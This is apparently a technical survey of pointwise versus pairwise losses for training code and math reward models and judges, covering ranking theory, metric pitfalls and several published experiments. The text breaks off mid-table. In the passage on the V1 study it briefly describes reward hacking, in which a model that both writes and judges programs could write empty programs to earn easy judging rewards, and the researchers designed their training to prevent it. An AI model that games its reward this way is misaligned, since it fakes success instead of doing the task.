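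The experiment doesn't show which loss is better for code. Its classifier's labels came from comparisons, so a good response that lost to a better one was labeled 0. Test results label each program on its own, which should make classification easier. The errors also differ, since wrong labels in the experiment were most common when two responses were close in quality, whereas a weak test suite can label a badly flawed program "correct" every time.

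The same study found that comparing responses to different prompts worked better than comparing responses to the same prompt, which seems to contradict the argument for using pairs from one problem. The advantage was greatest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses to the same prompt. Random responses to one prompt were often too similar for the simulated judge to label reliably, and mixing prompts gave larger differences.

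For code, mixing problems would bring back the difficulty shortcut. If a developer paired correct and incorrect programs at random from the easy and hard problems described earlier, a model that scores programs only by problem difficulty would order 81% of the pairs correctly and 1% incorrectly, and tie on the rest. Tests can also separate two similar programs without a judge, so code benefits less from the larger differences between problems.

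### What happens with enough data?

Older work on bipartite ranking, the task of scoring positive examples above negative ones, shows that pointwise losses can also learn the best order. The best possible ranking sorts examples by their true probability of being positive. A model that estimates this probability well therefore ranks well too. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, proves a bound for cross-entropy:

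ranking regret ≤ √(excess cross-entropy) / (√2 · p(1 − p))

Here ranking regret is how far pooled AUC falls below its best possible value, excess cross-entropy is how far the loss is above its minimum, and p is the share of positive examples. Squared error has a similar bound, so as a pointwise loss approaches its minimum, the ranking must approach the best one.

The guarantee is weak for imperfect models. If half of the programs are correct, a cross-entropy within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees only that AUC is within 0.28 of its best value. A cross-entropy within 0.0001 of its minimum reduces that gap to at most 0.028.

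The bound also applies to ranking pooled across problems, whereas best-of-N selection depends on the order within each problem. With 10,000 equally represented problems, only about one random pair in 10,000 contains two programs for the same problem. The error in pooled AUC could therefore be small even if the model makes serious mistakes on these pairs. A model that learned the exact probabilities would still order the programs within every problem correctly.

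Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that minimizing the pairwise logistic loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss, leads to the best AUC with unlimited data. Another pairwise loss, the hinge loss with a margin of 1, can fail to do so. For example, if three programs have 20%, 50% and 80% chances of being correct, the average hinge loss for each pair is lowest when the program more likely to be correct scores exactly 1 higher. But if the 80% program scores 1 higher than the 50% program, and the 50% program scores 1 higher than the 20% program, then the 80% program scores 2 higher than the 20% program. No set of scores can therefore minimize the loss for all three pairs, and for some data the scores that minimize the overall loss don't give the best ranking.

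Gao and Zhou also show that the pointwise and pairwise versions of the exponential loss become equivalent with unlimited data. Any lasting advantage of a pairwise loss must therefore come from limited data or from a model that can't represent the true probabilities, and both limits apply to real code reward models.

### Is the pairwise loss "strictly easier to optimize"?

Jain and colleagues found that their code verifier chose better programs when they trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. They suggest that this loss is "strictly easier to optimize" because the verifier only has to judge relative performance. They compare this to an observation that models that score reasoning steps learn a step's advantage (how much it improves on the average step from the same point) more easily than its expected final reward. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the starting point's difficulty,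 much as comparing programs for the same problem removes the effect of the problem's difficulty.

The hypothesis is right that the pairwise loss has a less demanding goal, because it leaves each problem's offset free. "Strictly" goes too far, however. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, value regression did better when there were no offsets, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments, classification did better when many labels were wrong. Taken together, the results suggest that the better loss depends on the data:

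| | Favors a pairwise loss | Favors a pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | varies widely, and the model can't judge it well | varies little, or the problem statement makes it clear |
| Programs for each problem | many, including both correct and incorrect ones | few, or nearly all correct or all incorrect |
| Features that predict correctness | often differ between programs for one problem | differ mainly between problems |
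| Errors in preference labels | rare | common |

Code data often fit both columns. Contest problems vary widely in difficulty, which favors pairs, but many of them produce no pairs at all.

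## What happens when the two signals are compared on the same data?

Four further studies, two on code and two on math, compared pointwise and pairwise losses by training reward models on the same labeled solutions. The pairwise loss did better in three, and the pointwise loss did better in the fourth by more than ten points. The studies used different metrics, and the choice of metric can reverse a result.

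### How the metric can change the winner

Suppose a test set contains an easy problem and a hard one, with four programs for each. Model X scores nearly every program by the difficulty of its problem. Model Y ranks the correct programs first on both problems, but it scores every program for the hard problem above every program for the easy one.

| Program | Problem | Test result | Score from X | Score from Y |
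|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy | correct | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | easy | correct | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | easy | correct | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | easy | incorrect | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| E | hard | correct | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| F | hard | incorrect | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| G | hard | incorrect | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| H | hard | incorrect | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Four common metrics give these results:

| Metric | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUC | 0.69 | 0.44 |
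| Accuracy, with the median score as the threshold | 75% | 25% |
| Within-problem accuracy | 33% | 100% |
| Problems solved with best-of-4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Pooled AUC compares each of the four correct programs with each of the four incorrect ones, which makes 16 pairs. Only six of these pairs contain two programs for the same problem. Model Y gets all six right but still scores below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because it gets nine of the other ten wrong. A user who wants the best program for each problem should choose Y.

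The difficulty-only model described earlier is the opposite case, with a pooled AUC of 0.90 but a within-problem accuracy of only 50%.

Within-problem accuracy and best-of-N can also disagree, because best-of-N depends only on the top-ranked program. Suppose a problem has 16 programs, 4 of them correct, and the model ranks one incorrect program first, then the four correct ones, then the rest. It orders 44 of the 48 pairs correctly, or 92%, but best-of-16 selects an incorrect program.

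Researchers can measure best-of-N for many values of N from one set of scored programs. If n programs are ranked from highest to lowest score, the chance that a correct program at rank i has the highest score in a random group of N is C(n − i, N − 1) / C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The success rate is the sum of these chances over all correct programs. If the second and third of four programs are correct, best-of-2 succeeds in (2 + 1)/6, or half, of all pairs.

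A false-positive rate is the share of incorrect solutions that score above a fixed threshold. It changes when all scores rise or fall together, even if their order stays the same, so it means little without the share of correct solutions that the same threshold rejects.

### Cross-entropy and Bradley-Terry on short Python tasks

Jain and colleagues compared the losses while building μCode, a system that writes a program, reads the error messages from a public test and tries again, for up to three turns. At each turn, a language model writes several programs, and a learned verifier helps choose which one to continue with. After each training round, the researchers fine-tune the language model to write the program that the verifier scores highest for each problem.

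For the loss comparison, the researchers dropped the repeated turns. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote programs for MBPP, whose training set has 374 problems, and tests labeled each program as correct or incorrect. The researchers then trained two verifiers from the same 1-billion-parameter model, each with a new linear head. One learned from the individual labels with cross-entropy, and the other learned from pairs of one correct and one incorrect program with the Bradley-Terry loss.

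Each verifier then picked one of N new programs that the same language model wrote for each problem, using 500 MBPP test problems and the 164 HumanEval problems. The Bradley-Terry verifier made better choices on both benchmarks, which the paper shows in a graph without exact figures. The paper also trains 8-billion-parameter verifiers for other experiments but does not compare the losses at that size.

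μCode's other results give an idea of how much a verifier can add. With five programs per turn from the untrained language models, the success rates were:

| How the system chose a program | MBPP, 1B | HumanEval, 1B | MBPP, 8B | HumanEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.4 | 23.0 | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| By verifier score | 40.3 | 27.0 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| By a public test | 48.6 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
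| By the test, then verifier score | 48.5 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 61.2 |

Choosing programs with a verifier added two to six points over choosing at random, and running a public test usually added more. When Jain and colleagues ranked programs from the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, a verifier trained on that model's programs did up to 4.3 points better than one trained on the original model's programs.

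The loss comparison is a well-designed test of selection because it uses best-of-N, with the same language model and labels for both losses. However, it uses only 374 problems and two passes over the data, so a cross-entropy verifier could lower its loss by memorizing which problems are hard, which would not help it on new ones. A pairwise verifier gains nothing from memorizing difficulty. This could explain the pairwise loss's advantage, which might shrink with thousands of problems, but Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation. They acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to languages other than Python.

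### Squared error and Bradley-Terry on contest problems

In *MARTI-MARS²*, Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. In their system, several language models search for a program together, guided by the problem's few public tests. Programs that pass these tests can still fail the private ones, so the researchers trained a reward model to choose among them.

Like CodeScaler's developers, they started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and took their problems from DeepCoder. The labels came from private tests. They trained one version of the reward model with squared error and another with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same programs for both.

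The researchers tested both signals on programs for 175 LiveCodeBench problems. One set of programs came from the language models before reinforcement learning and the other from the same models afterwards. About half the programs in each set were correct.

| Reward model | AUC, before | AUC, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
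| Bradley-Terry | 67.4 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Squared error | 78.7 | 79.3 | 69.9 | 71.6 |

Training with squared error gave an AUC 11.3 points higher on the first set and 12.6 points higher on the second. The implications for selection depend on whether the researchers pooled the programs from all problems, which the paper does not state. Its definition of accuracy suggests that they did, since it uses the median predicted score as a single threshold.

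The published numbers provide stronger evidence. The paper also reports the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the order of the scores agrees with the pass-or-fail labels. For a set of programs without tied scores, of which a share p is correct, this correlation is approximately

√(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUC − 1)

If half of the programs are correct, the first factor is 0.866. An AUC of 0.667 then implies a correlation of 0.289, which is the figure Wang and colleagues report for the Bradley-Terry version. All six of their correlations fit this formula to within 0.002. They would not fit if they were averages over problems with different shares of correct programs, because the factor falls to 0.52 when 90% of a problem's programs are correct. They would also fit if every problem had equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, but the paper describes a balance only for each benchmark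 as a whole. Pooling programs across problems is therefore a much more likely explanation.

Pooled AUC favors a reward model that recognizes hard problems. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that wrote the test programs, solved 50.3% of the 175 problems on the first attempt and 68.6% within 60 attempts. By these figures, the 31.4% of problems it never solved would supply about 63% of its incorrect programs. No reward model can choose a correct program for those problems, but scoring all of their programs low raises pooled AUC. Squared error, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, rewards a model for learning to do this.

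The Bradley-Terry model's free offsets could account for the whole gap between the two versions. Suppose both models had normally distributed scores and a within-problem AUC of 0.793, making them equally good at selection. If the Bradley-Terry model's offsets varied randomly from problem to problem, with a standard deviation 1.6 times that of the scores of equally correct programs for one problem, its pooled AUC would fall to 0.667.

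Pooling alone does not explain why the Bradley-Terry version scored 66.7, below the 73.0 of its own starting model. Skywork's developers had also trained the starting model on preference pairs, so its offsets were just as unconstrained. The offsets may have drifted further during the new training, which would not affect selection. Alternatively, the model may have become worse at judging programs, for example because the training settings did not suit the pairwise loss. CodeScaler chose better programs than the same starting model, which is evidence that pairwise training from that model can work, though CodeScaler was trained with different pairs and settings.

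A within-problem AUC or a best-of-N test of both versions would distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues report neither for the Bradley-Terry version. They used only the squared-error version in their search system, where it had little effect on selection. Across five combinations and training stages of the language models, using it to choose among programs that had passed the public tests changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +2.2 points. One problem is 0.6 points, so the largest gain was four problems. Choosing among programs that have already passed some tests is harder than choosing among all of them, but the result shows that a high pooled AUC does not guarantee much improvement in selection.

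Although their labels came from the same programs, the two versions also learned from different amounts of data. This is because the Bradley-Terry version got few or no pairs from problems that all the language models solved or all of them failed.

### Three losses on math solutions

Li and Zhu measured both selection and within-problem ranking, but for math. Their reward model, HSRM, uses a small neural network with about 2 million parameters to score each solution. The network's input is not the solution's text but the hidden states that the language model computed while writing it, taken at the end of each reasoning step.

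Qwen3-1.7B wrote 64 solutions to each of 500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Li and Zhu trained the same network with three losses: cross-entropy, ListMLE and their within-problem version of the Bradley-Terry loss. Each version then chose among eight solutions to each of 819 new GSM8K problems and 350 new MATH-500 problems. The table shows averages over several training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

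| Problems | Loss | Best-of-8 success | Within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Bradley-Terry | 85.93 ± 0.56 | 0.718 ± 0.007 |
| GSM8K | ListMLE | 84.59 ± 1.41 | 0.694 ± 0.027 |
| GSM8K | Cross-entropy | 83.91 ± 0.45 | 0.687 ± 0.006 |
| MATH-500 | Bradley-Terry | 66.91 ± 0.89 | 0.620 ± 0.014 |
| MATH-500 | ListMLE | 66.69 ± 1.40 | 0.614 ± 0.016 |
| MATH-500 | Cross-entropy | 66.57 ± 2.15 | 0.587 ± 0.017 |

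On GSM8K, the pairwise loss beat cross-entropy by 2.0 points, or about 17 problems, several times the variation between runs. On MATH-500, it led by only 0.3 points, or about one problem, well within that variation. Its lead in within-problem AUC, however, was about 0.03 on both sets. So on MATH-500, the pairwise loss ordered more pairs correctly but did not put a correct solution first noticeably more often.

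ListMLE came second on every measure. On GSM8K its results also varied much more from run to run than those of the other two losses. This fits the earlier argument that ListMLE has to learn an arbitrary order among solutions with the same label, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

Other choices mattered as much as the loss. Increasing the number of GSM8K training problems from 25 to 500 raised best-of-8 success from 83.4% to 86.2%. Replacing the hidden states with the solution text, read by a small network trained from scratch, lowered success from 86.3% to 82.2% and within-problem AUC to 0.519, barely better than chance.

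HSRM's loss comparison is the cleanest of the four because it changes only the loss and directly measures the order within each problem. But Li and Zhu did not test code, and a 2-million-parameter network that takes hidden states as input is very different from a language model that takes a program as input. Such a small network may have less capacity to learn difficulty and correctness together, which would favor a loss that ignores difficulty.

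### Rewards for single reasoning steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* compares the losses on single steps of math solutions. Reward models for steps typically learn with cross-entropy from datasets such as PRM800K, in which each step of a solution has a label. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. According to the paper, this imbalance makes reward models rate steps as correct too often.

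The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing reward model for math steps, on identical sets of correct and incorrect steps, once with each kind of loss. Each pair in the pairwise version continues the same partial solution, much as a pair of programs answers the same problem. They then counted how many of the roughly 13,100 incorrect steps in a benchmark called PRMBench each model accepted:

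| Model | Incorrect steps accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9,109 | 69.34% |
| Fine-tuned with cross-entropy | 8,836 | 67.26% |
| Fine-tuned with the pairwise loss | 8,112 | 61.75% |

The paper gives a reason to focus on false positives. Imagine a reward model that only accepts or rejects, and a user who picks one of the accepted solutions. If a share p of solutions is correct, and the model accepts every correct solution and a share α of the incorrect ones, then with many samples the success rate approaches

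p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If the model rejects some correct solutions but accepts no incorrect ones, the success rate still approaches 100%, though the user needs more samples. When 20% of solutions are correct, a false-positive rate of 67.26% limits success to 27.1%, and a rate of 61.75% limits it to 28.8%. In this simplified setting, lowering the false-positive rate by 5.5 points therefore raises the limit on success by less than two points.

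A model can also lower its false-positive rate by being stricter with all steps. The paper does not report what share of correct steps the two directly compared models reject, but it does for some related models. PRISM, the full training method the paper proposes, combines the pairwise loss with extra incorrect steps and a schedule that moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

| Model | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score | Estimated separation |
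|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 | 1.21 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 | 1.19 |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 augmented examples | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 | 1.11 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 | 1.21 |

The last column uses the two error rates to roughly estimate the distance, in standard deviations, between the scores of correct and incorrect steps. It assumes that both sets of scores follow normal curves of the same width. By this estimate, PRISM separates correct steps from incorrect ones no better than its starting model does, and its lower false-positive rate comes entirely from stricter scoring. The pairwise loss still does better than the pointwise one, despite using far less data. However, real scores may not follow normal curves, and the paper's plot of the two error rates across thresholds favors PRISM over the starting model.

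Strictness alone does not help best-of-N selection with continuous scores, because selection uses no threshold. PRISM did select better answers than its starting model on math problems and on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the programs. But these tests compare the full method with the starting model, so they can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra data and the schedule.

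The result may not carry over to code for two further reasons. First, PRISM's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap in a pair is largest when the correct step scores 1 and the incorrect step scores 0. Its pairwise loss therefore also pulls scores towards absolute values, unlike the usual Bradley-Terry loss on unbounded scores. Second, the labels can be imbalanced in the other direction for code. About 97% of the programs that GPT-Neo wrote for Inala and colleagues were wrong, and a pointwise model trained on such data would tend to reject too many programs.

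### An earlier contrast between "ranked" and "binary" data

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the 2021 study that trained a preference model on Python functions, found that preference models performed much better than imitation learning on "ranked" data but barely better on "binary" data. These terms describe the labels, and the study used the same pairwise loss for both, so the result is not evidence that a ranking loss works better than a classification loss.

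The paper's binary tasks, which have right and wrong answers, include code correctness, four sets of ethics questions, and predicting the last word of a passage. Its ranked tasks involve judging which of several options is better, such as two summaries of an article. The paper compares the preference model with a language model trained to imitate the good examples, which ranks answers by the probability it assigns them.

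On the code task, preference modeling did about as well as imitation. The researchers suggest that imitation did well because their models had already trained on millions of Python files. For some models, the preference model's choices succeeded less often when it chose among more programs, because a larger group contains more incorrect programs that it scores too highly.

A different experiment in the same study comes closer to a comparison of losses. Before training preference models on small datasets, the researchers pretrained them on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. In the ranked version, the better text A had to score above the worse text B. In the binary version, the researchers replaced each pair with two new ones:

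- A with the label "good" ranks above A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" ranks above B with the label "good".

Each new pair contains the same text twice, once labeled "good" and once labeled "bad". Let s(x) be the score of text x labeled "good" minus its score labeled "bad". The Bradley-Terry loss for the first pair is −log σ(s(A)), which is the cross-entropy for a single text with the label 1. The loss for the second pair is −log σ(−s(B)), which is the cross-entropy for a single text with the label 0. The binary version is therefore pointwise training written as a pairwise loss.

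After further training on 500 pairs from a new task, models pretrained on binary correctness labels were on average 5 points more accurate than those pretrained on rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. The researchers suggest that ranked pretraining teaches a model a fixed order of texts, which it has to unlearn when a new task calls for a different order. The result concerns transfer to other tasks, so it does not show which loss is better for a model that will keep judging the same kind of programs.

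### What differs between the comparisons

| Study | Task | Training data | Losses | Metric | Better loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | short Python tasks | programs for MBPP's 374 training problems | cross-entropy, Bradley-Terry | best-of-N | Bradley-Terry |
| Wang and colleagues | contest problems in code | DeepCoder, 8 programs per problem from each model | squared error, Bradley-Terry | AUC, probably pooled | squared error |
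| Li and Zhu | school math | 500 problems, 64 solutions each | cross-entropy, ListMLE, Bradley-Terry | best-of-8 and within-problem AUC | Bradley-Terry |
| Li and Zhu | competition math | 150 problems, 64 solutions each | cross-entropy, ListMLE, Bradley-Terry | best-of-8 and within-problem AUC | Bradley-Terry on AUC, no clear winner on best-of-8 |
| *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* | single steps in math | matched correct and incorrect steps | cross-entropy, Bradley-Terry | false-positive rate | Bradley-Terry |
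| *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* | general text | forum and Wikipedia pairs | Bradley-Terry, and a version equivalent to cross-entropy | accuracy after training on a new task | the version equivalent to cross-entropy |

The results differ largely by metric. The Bradley-Terry loss won or tied where researchers measured how well a model chose among or ordered solutions to one problem. The large win for a pointwise loss on code came from a metric that probably pools solutions to different problems. Pairwise training may ignore problem difficulty while pointwise training learns it, which would explain this pattern, but other differences between the studies could also explain it.

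The studies differ in their pointwise loss. Wang and colleagues used squared error, while the three studies that favor Bradley-Terry used cross-entropy, and none of the four tried both. Squared error is less affected by wrong labels, so it might have done better than cross-entropy in the other three.

The starting models differ too. Jain and colleagues gave a language model a new linear head, and Li and Zhu trained a small network from scratch. Wang and colleagues began with a reward model already trained on many general preference pairs, and absolute labels did better. More pairs may add little to such a model, while absolute labels give it new information. The step-level study instead added a pairwise loss to a model already trained on absolute labels, and again the loss that was new to the model did better.

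Training settings are another possible cause. The two losses produce updates of different sizes, so a learning rate that suits one may be too high or too low for the other. Li and Zhu used the same settings for every loss, which makes the comparison simple but does not show how well each loss could do with its own best settings. A two-point difference like theirs on GSM8K could depend on the choice of settings.

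On general chat data, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression on ratings beat Bradley-Terry training on preferences over the same answers by a large margin, across many starting models. A rating records how good an answer is, which a preference leaves out. A pass-or-fail label carries less detail than a rating, so pointwise training on code has less of this advantage.

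The only direct evidence on selecting programs comes from Jain and colleagues' experiment, which used a 1-billion-parameter verifier and short Python tasks. Wang and colleagues used a larger model and harder problems, but their comparison does not show which of their two reward models would choose better programs.

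## Do models that read two solutions side by side judge better?

A reward model trained on pairs still reads one program at a time when scoring. A side-by-side judge is a language model that reads a problem and two or more programs together, reasons about them in writing, and names the best program or ranks them all. It can check, for example, whether two programs treat the same edge case differently. Three research groups have trained such judges for code with reinforcement learning.

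### Test results as the answer key

This training needs no examples of good judging. Researchers sample programs, run the tests and keep the results hidden from the judge. The judge then writes several answers to the same prompt, each with reasoning and a verdict. A script rewards each answer by comparing its verdict with the test results, ignoring the reasoning. GRPO then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, including their reasoning.

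Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained the judge on lists of two to five programs in which exactly one was correct. The judge earned 1 for naming the correct program, 0 for naming another and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. This training doesn't cover lists with several correct programs or none, which may occur in real use.

### One program or two

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) first compared the two ways of judging without any training. A language model wrote several programs per problem, then either scored each one alone from 1 to 10 or read two at a time and scored both. The table shows how often the selected program was correct, in percent.

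| Model | Benchmark | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | CodeContests | 66.1 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | CodeContests | 39.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Lite (300 GitHub issues) | 28.3 | 33.3 |

Scoring each program separately often failed to distinguish the candidates. On one problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 programs the maximum score and selected a brute-force solution that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared programs instead, it chose a correct one with a faster algorithm.

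Comparisons can also use more calls to the model, up to 48 for 16 programs. Singh and colleagues therefore tested both methods with the same total number of calls, including those used to write the programs. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the code benchmarks with comparisons and about 33% with single scores. But the single-score method used its extra calls to write and score more programs. Scoring the same 16 programs several times and averaging the scores might have helped more, because averages are less likely to tie.

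The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write and judge programs at the same time, using the DeepCoder problems. For each problem, the model wrote four programs and made four judgments. One version, V1-PointRL, judged programs one at a time, with this reward:

r = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the model's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The 0.2 threshold changes the rewards as follows:

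| Score v | No threshold, correct program | No threshold, incorrect program | Threshold, correct program | Threshold, incorrect program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Without the threshold, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. If the model thinks a program has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward for a score v is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)v, which is 0.5 for every v when p = 0.5. A model that can't yet tell correct programs from incorrect ones therefore gains nothing on average by choosing another score, and 0.5 is the only score that carries no risk. Singh and colleagues found that training settled on 0.5. With the threshold, 0.5 earns nothing, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average.

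The threshold also discourages intermediate scores. If the model thinks a program is 70% likely to be correct, a score of 1 has an expected reward of 0.7, while a score of 0.7 gets no reward. Expected cross-entropy would instead be lowest at a prediction of 0.7. A judge trained with the thresholded reward may give many programs the top score and have no way to choose among them.

The other version, V1-PairRL, read two programs together. Its reward was the average of the same formula over both programs, so it was not a ranking reward. A judge that gave a correct program 0.7 and an incorrect one 0.3 would rank them correctly but earn no reward. If both programs were correct, the judge would earn the full reward by scoring both 1.

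Singh and colleagues left out pairs of incorrect programs to prevent a form of reward hacking. The same model wrote and judged the programs, so it could learn to write empty ones, which are easy to recognize as wrong, and be rewarded for judging them correctly.

Given 16 programs per problem, V1-PairRL chose a correct one for 53.9% of the problems in one edition of LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.4% for V1-PointRL. It also led by 6.8 points on a later edition and by 7.3 on CodeContests. Part of the lead may come from extra judging, since V1-PairRL made 32 comparisons per problem, scoring each program four times on average, while V1-PointRL scored each program once.

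Each version also judged only the programs it had written. On CodeContests, a single program from V1-PairRL was about 6 points more likely to be correct than one from V1-PointRL, so better programs could explain most of V1-PairRL's 7.3-point lead there. To compare the judging alone, both versions would have to judge the same programs.

### What matters in training a code judge

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained judges of three sizes and removed one part of the training method at a time. The full method used GRPO with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the smallest and largest judges lost with each removal, averaged over four test sets. Judges trained with the full method scored 44.4% at 1.5 billion parameters and 80.5% at 14 billion. Random guessing would score 32.1%.

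| Removed from training | Loss at 1.5B | Loss at 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 9.0 | 26.3 |
| On-policy answers | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Wrong answers | 12.1 | about 12.6 |

"On-policy" here refers only to the judge's answers, because the programs were fixed in advance in every version. Without on-policy answers, the judge learned from a stored set of right and wrong verdicts. This damaged the small judge so badly that only 43% of its answers contained a readable verdict. The large judge was harmed much less, and training it this way cost about $5,500 instead of $29,000, based on the reported cost per step.

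The judges with and without long reasoning also started from different models, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to reasoning alone. With the same starting model, raising the token limit from 4,000 to 16,000 improved the 14-billion-parameter judge from 62.7% to 80.5%. The best judge's accuracy was 67% when the incorrect programs were near misses that passed 70% to 90% of their tests, compared with 88% on easier lists from the same kinds of models.

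The researchers also tried four rewards on a 7-billion-parameter judge and tested each version on pairs of programs:

| What the judge reads | What it must produce | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two to five programs | the name of the best one | 80.0% |
| Two programs | a score for each | 78.2% |
| Two to five programs | a score for each | 77.4% |
| Two programs | the name of the better one | 77.2% |

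Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Judges did better on lists when they named the best program and slightly better on pairs when they scored the programs, so neither method was better in general. Longer lists may help because a guess is less likely to be right, but they helped only when the judge had to name the best program. No version read one program alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether reading programs side by side improves judging.

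The best of these judges also worked well for best-of-N selection. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random selection was correct 15.6% of the time, and perfect selection would have been correct 26.2% of the time. The 21 judges ranged from 16.6% to 24.8%, with the best achieving 87% of the possible gain over random selection.

### Can learning to judge improve writing?

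Jiao and colleagues trained language models to rank their own programs, with this reward for each ranking:

R = (correct–incorrect pairs in the right order) / (n₊ · n₋)

where n₊ is the number of correct programs and n₋ is the number of incorrect ones. With 3 correct and 5 incorrect programs, there are 15 such pairs. In the table, C stands for a correct program, I for an incorrect one, and the judge's first choice is on the left.

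| Ranking | Pairs in the right order | Ranking reward | Reward for the top choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C I I I I I | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 1 |
| I C C C I I I I | 12 of 15 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C I C I I C I I | 11 of 15 | 0.73 | 1 |
| I I I I I C C C | 0 of 15 | 0.00 | 0 |

The ranking reward gives different scores to rankings that a reward for the top choice scores the same. But it can favor a ranking with an incorrect program on top, as in the second row. In actual training, the judge ranked groups of four programs, so it had only three or four pairs to order correctly in each group.

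The researchers used the judge's reward alone, and the model wrote no new programs during training. It still became better at writing them. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, averaged over ten runs:

| Model that wrote the programs | Model that judged them | Pass@1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | untrained | 65.4 | 68.7 |
| Untrained | trained | 65.4 | 70.4 |
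| Trained | trained | 68.5 | 72.6 |

Using the trained model to judge the same programs raised the best-of-4 score by 1.7 points, and using it to write the programs too added another 2.2. A single program from the trained model was about as likely to be correct as the one the untrained model chose from four. Pass@1 also rose by 1.4 to 3.3 points for the three other models with published results. Three points on this benchmark is about four problems.

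Jiao and colleagues also trained the model to imitate correct rankings from a larger model. This improved judging but left pass@1 at 65.4%. Its best-of-4 result was 70.4%, the same as when the judge trained with reinforcement learning chose among the untrained model's programs. So the two methods taught judging about equally well, and reinforcement learning was better only at improving how the model wrote code.

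The researchers suggest that ranking teaches the model to recognize what makes code correct, such as how it handles edge cases, and that the model then uses this knowledge when it writes code. That alone doesn't explain why imitation had no such effect, and they acknowledge that the mechanism is only partly understood. The effect also depended on the reward. When the reward counted only the top choice, the judge ranked programs about as well, but pass@1 stayed at 65% to 66%.

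Ranking gave a pass@1 of 68.3% and a best-of-4 result of 72.6%, slightly better than the 67.1% and 71.4% from rewarding the model directly for writing correct programs. Each gap is less than two problems, so the two methods may be equally good. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to judge pairs and write programs at the same time also beat one that used all its samples for writing, by 2.7 to 8.7 points in pass@1.

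### Why this doesn't settle the choice of loss

Jiao and colleagues reward the judge for accurately ranking solutions to the same problem. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a scalar reward model, which scores each program separately, towards the same goal. Jiao and colleagues' results show that a model can learn a lot about correctness from relative rankings. They don't show that it learns more this way than from absolute labels, because no version was trained to judge using absolute labels.

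Singh and colleagues did the reverse, training both versions of their judge on absolute labels and mainly varying whether it read one program or two. Their results are evidence that reading programs together helps, but they don't show that a pairwise loss does.

Written reasoning is another difference between side-by-side judges and scalar models. Liu and colleagues found in their survey that reward models that write out an analysis typically do better on some reasoning tasks than scalar models built on the same language model, especially in best-of-N selection. If a side-by-side judge beats a scalar model, the reasoning may be responsible. An experiment to test the effect of the loss would have to keep the reasoning and the number of programs read the same, and change only whether the reward depends on each program's correctness label or on how the programs are ranked.

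### The number of comparisons

Scoring N programs one at a time takes N calls to the model, while comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe a cheaper scheme for reinforcement learning, mainly on math. It picks one answer at random as a "pivot" and compares every other answer with it. For 16 programs, the options are:

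| Method | Calls for N programs | Calls for 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Score each program alone | N | 16 |
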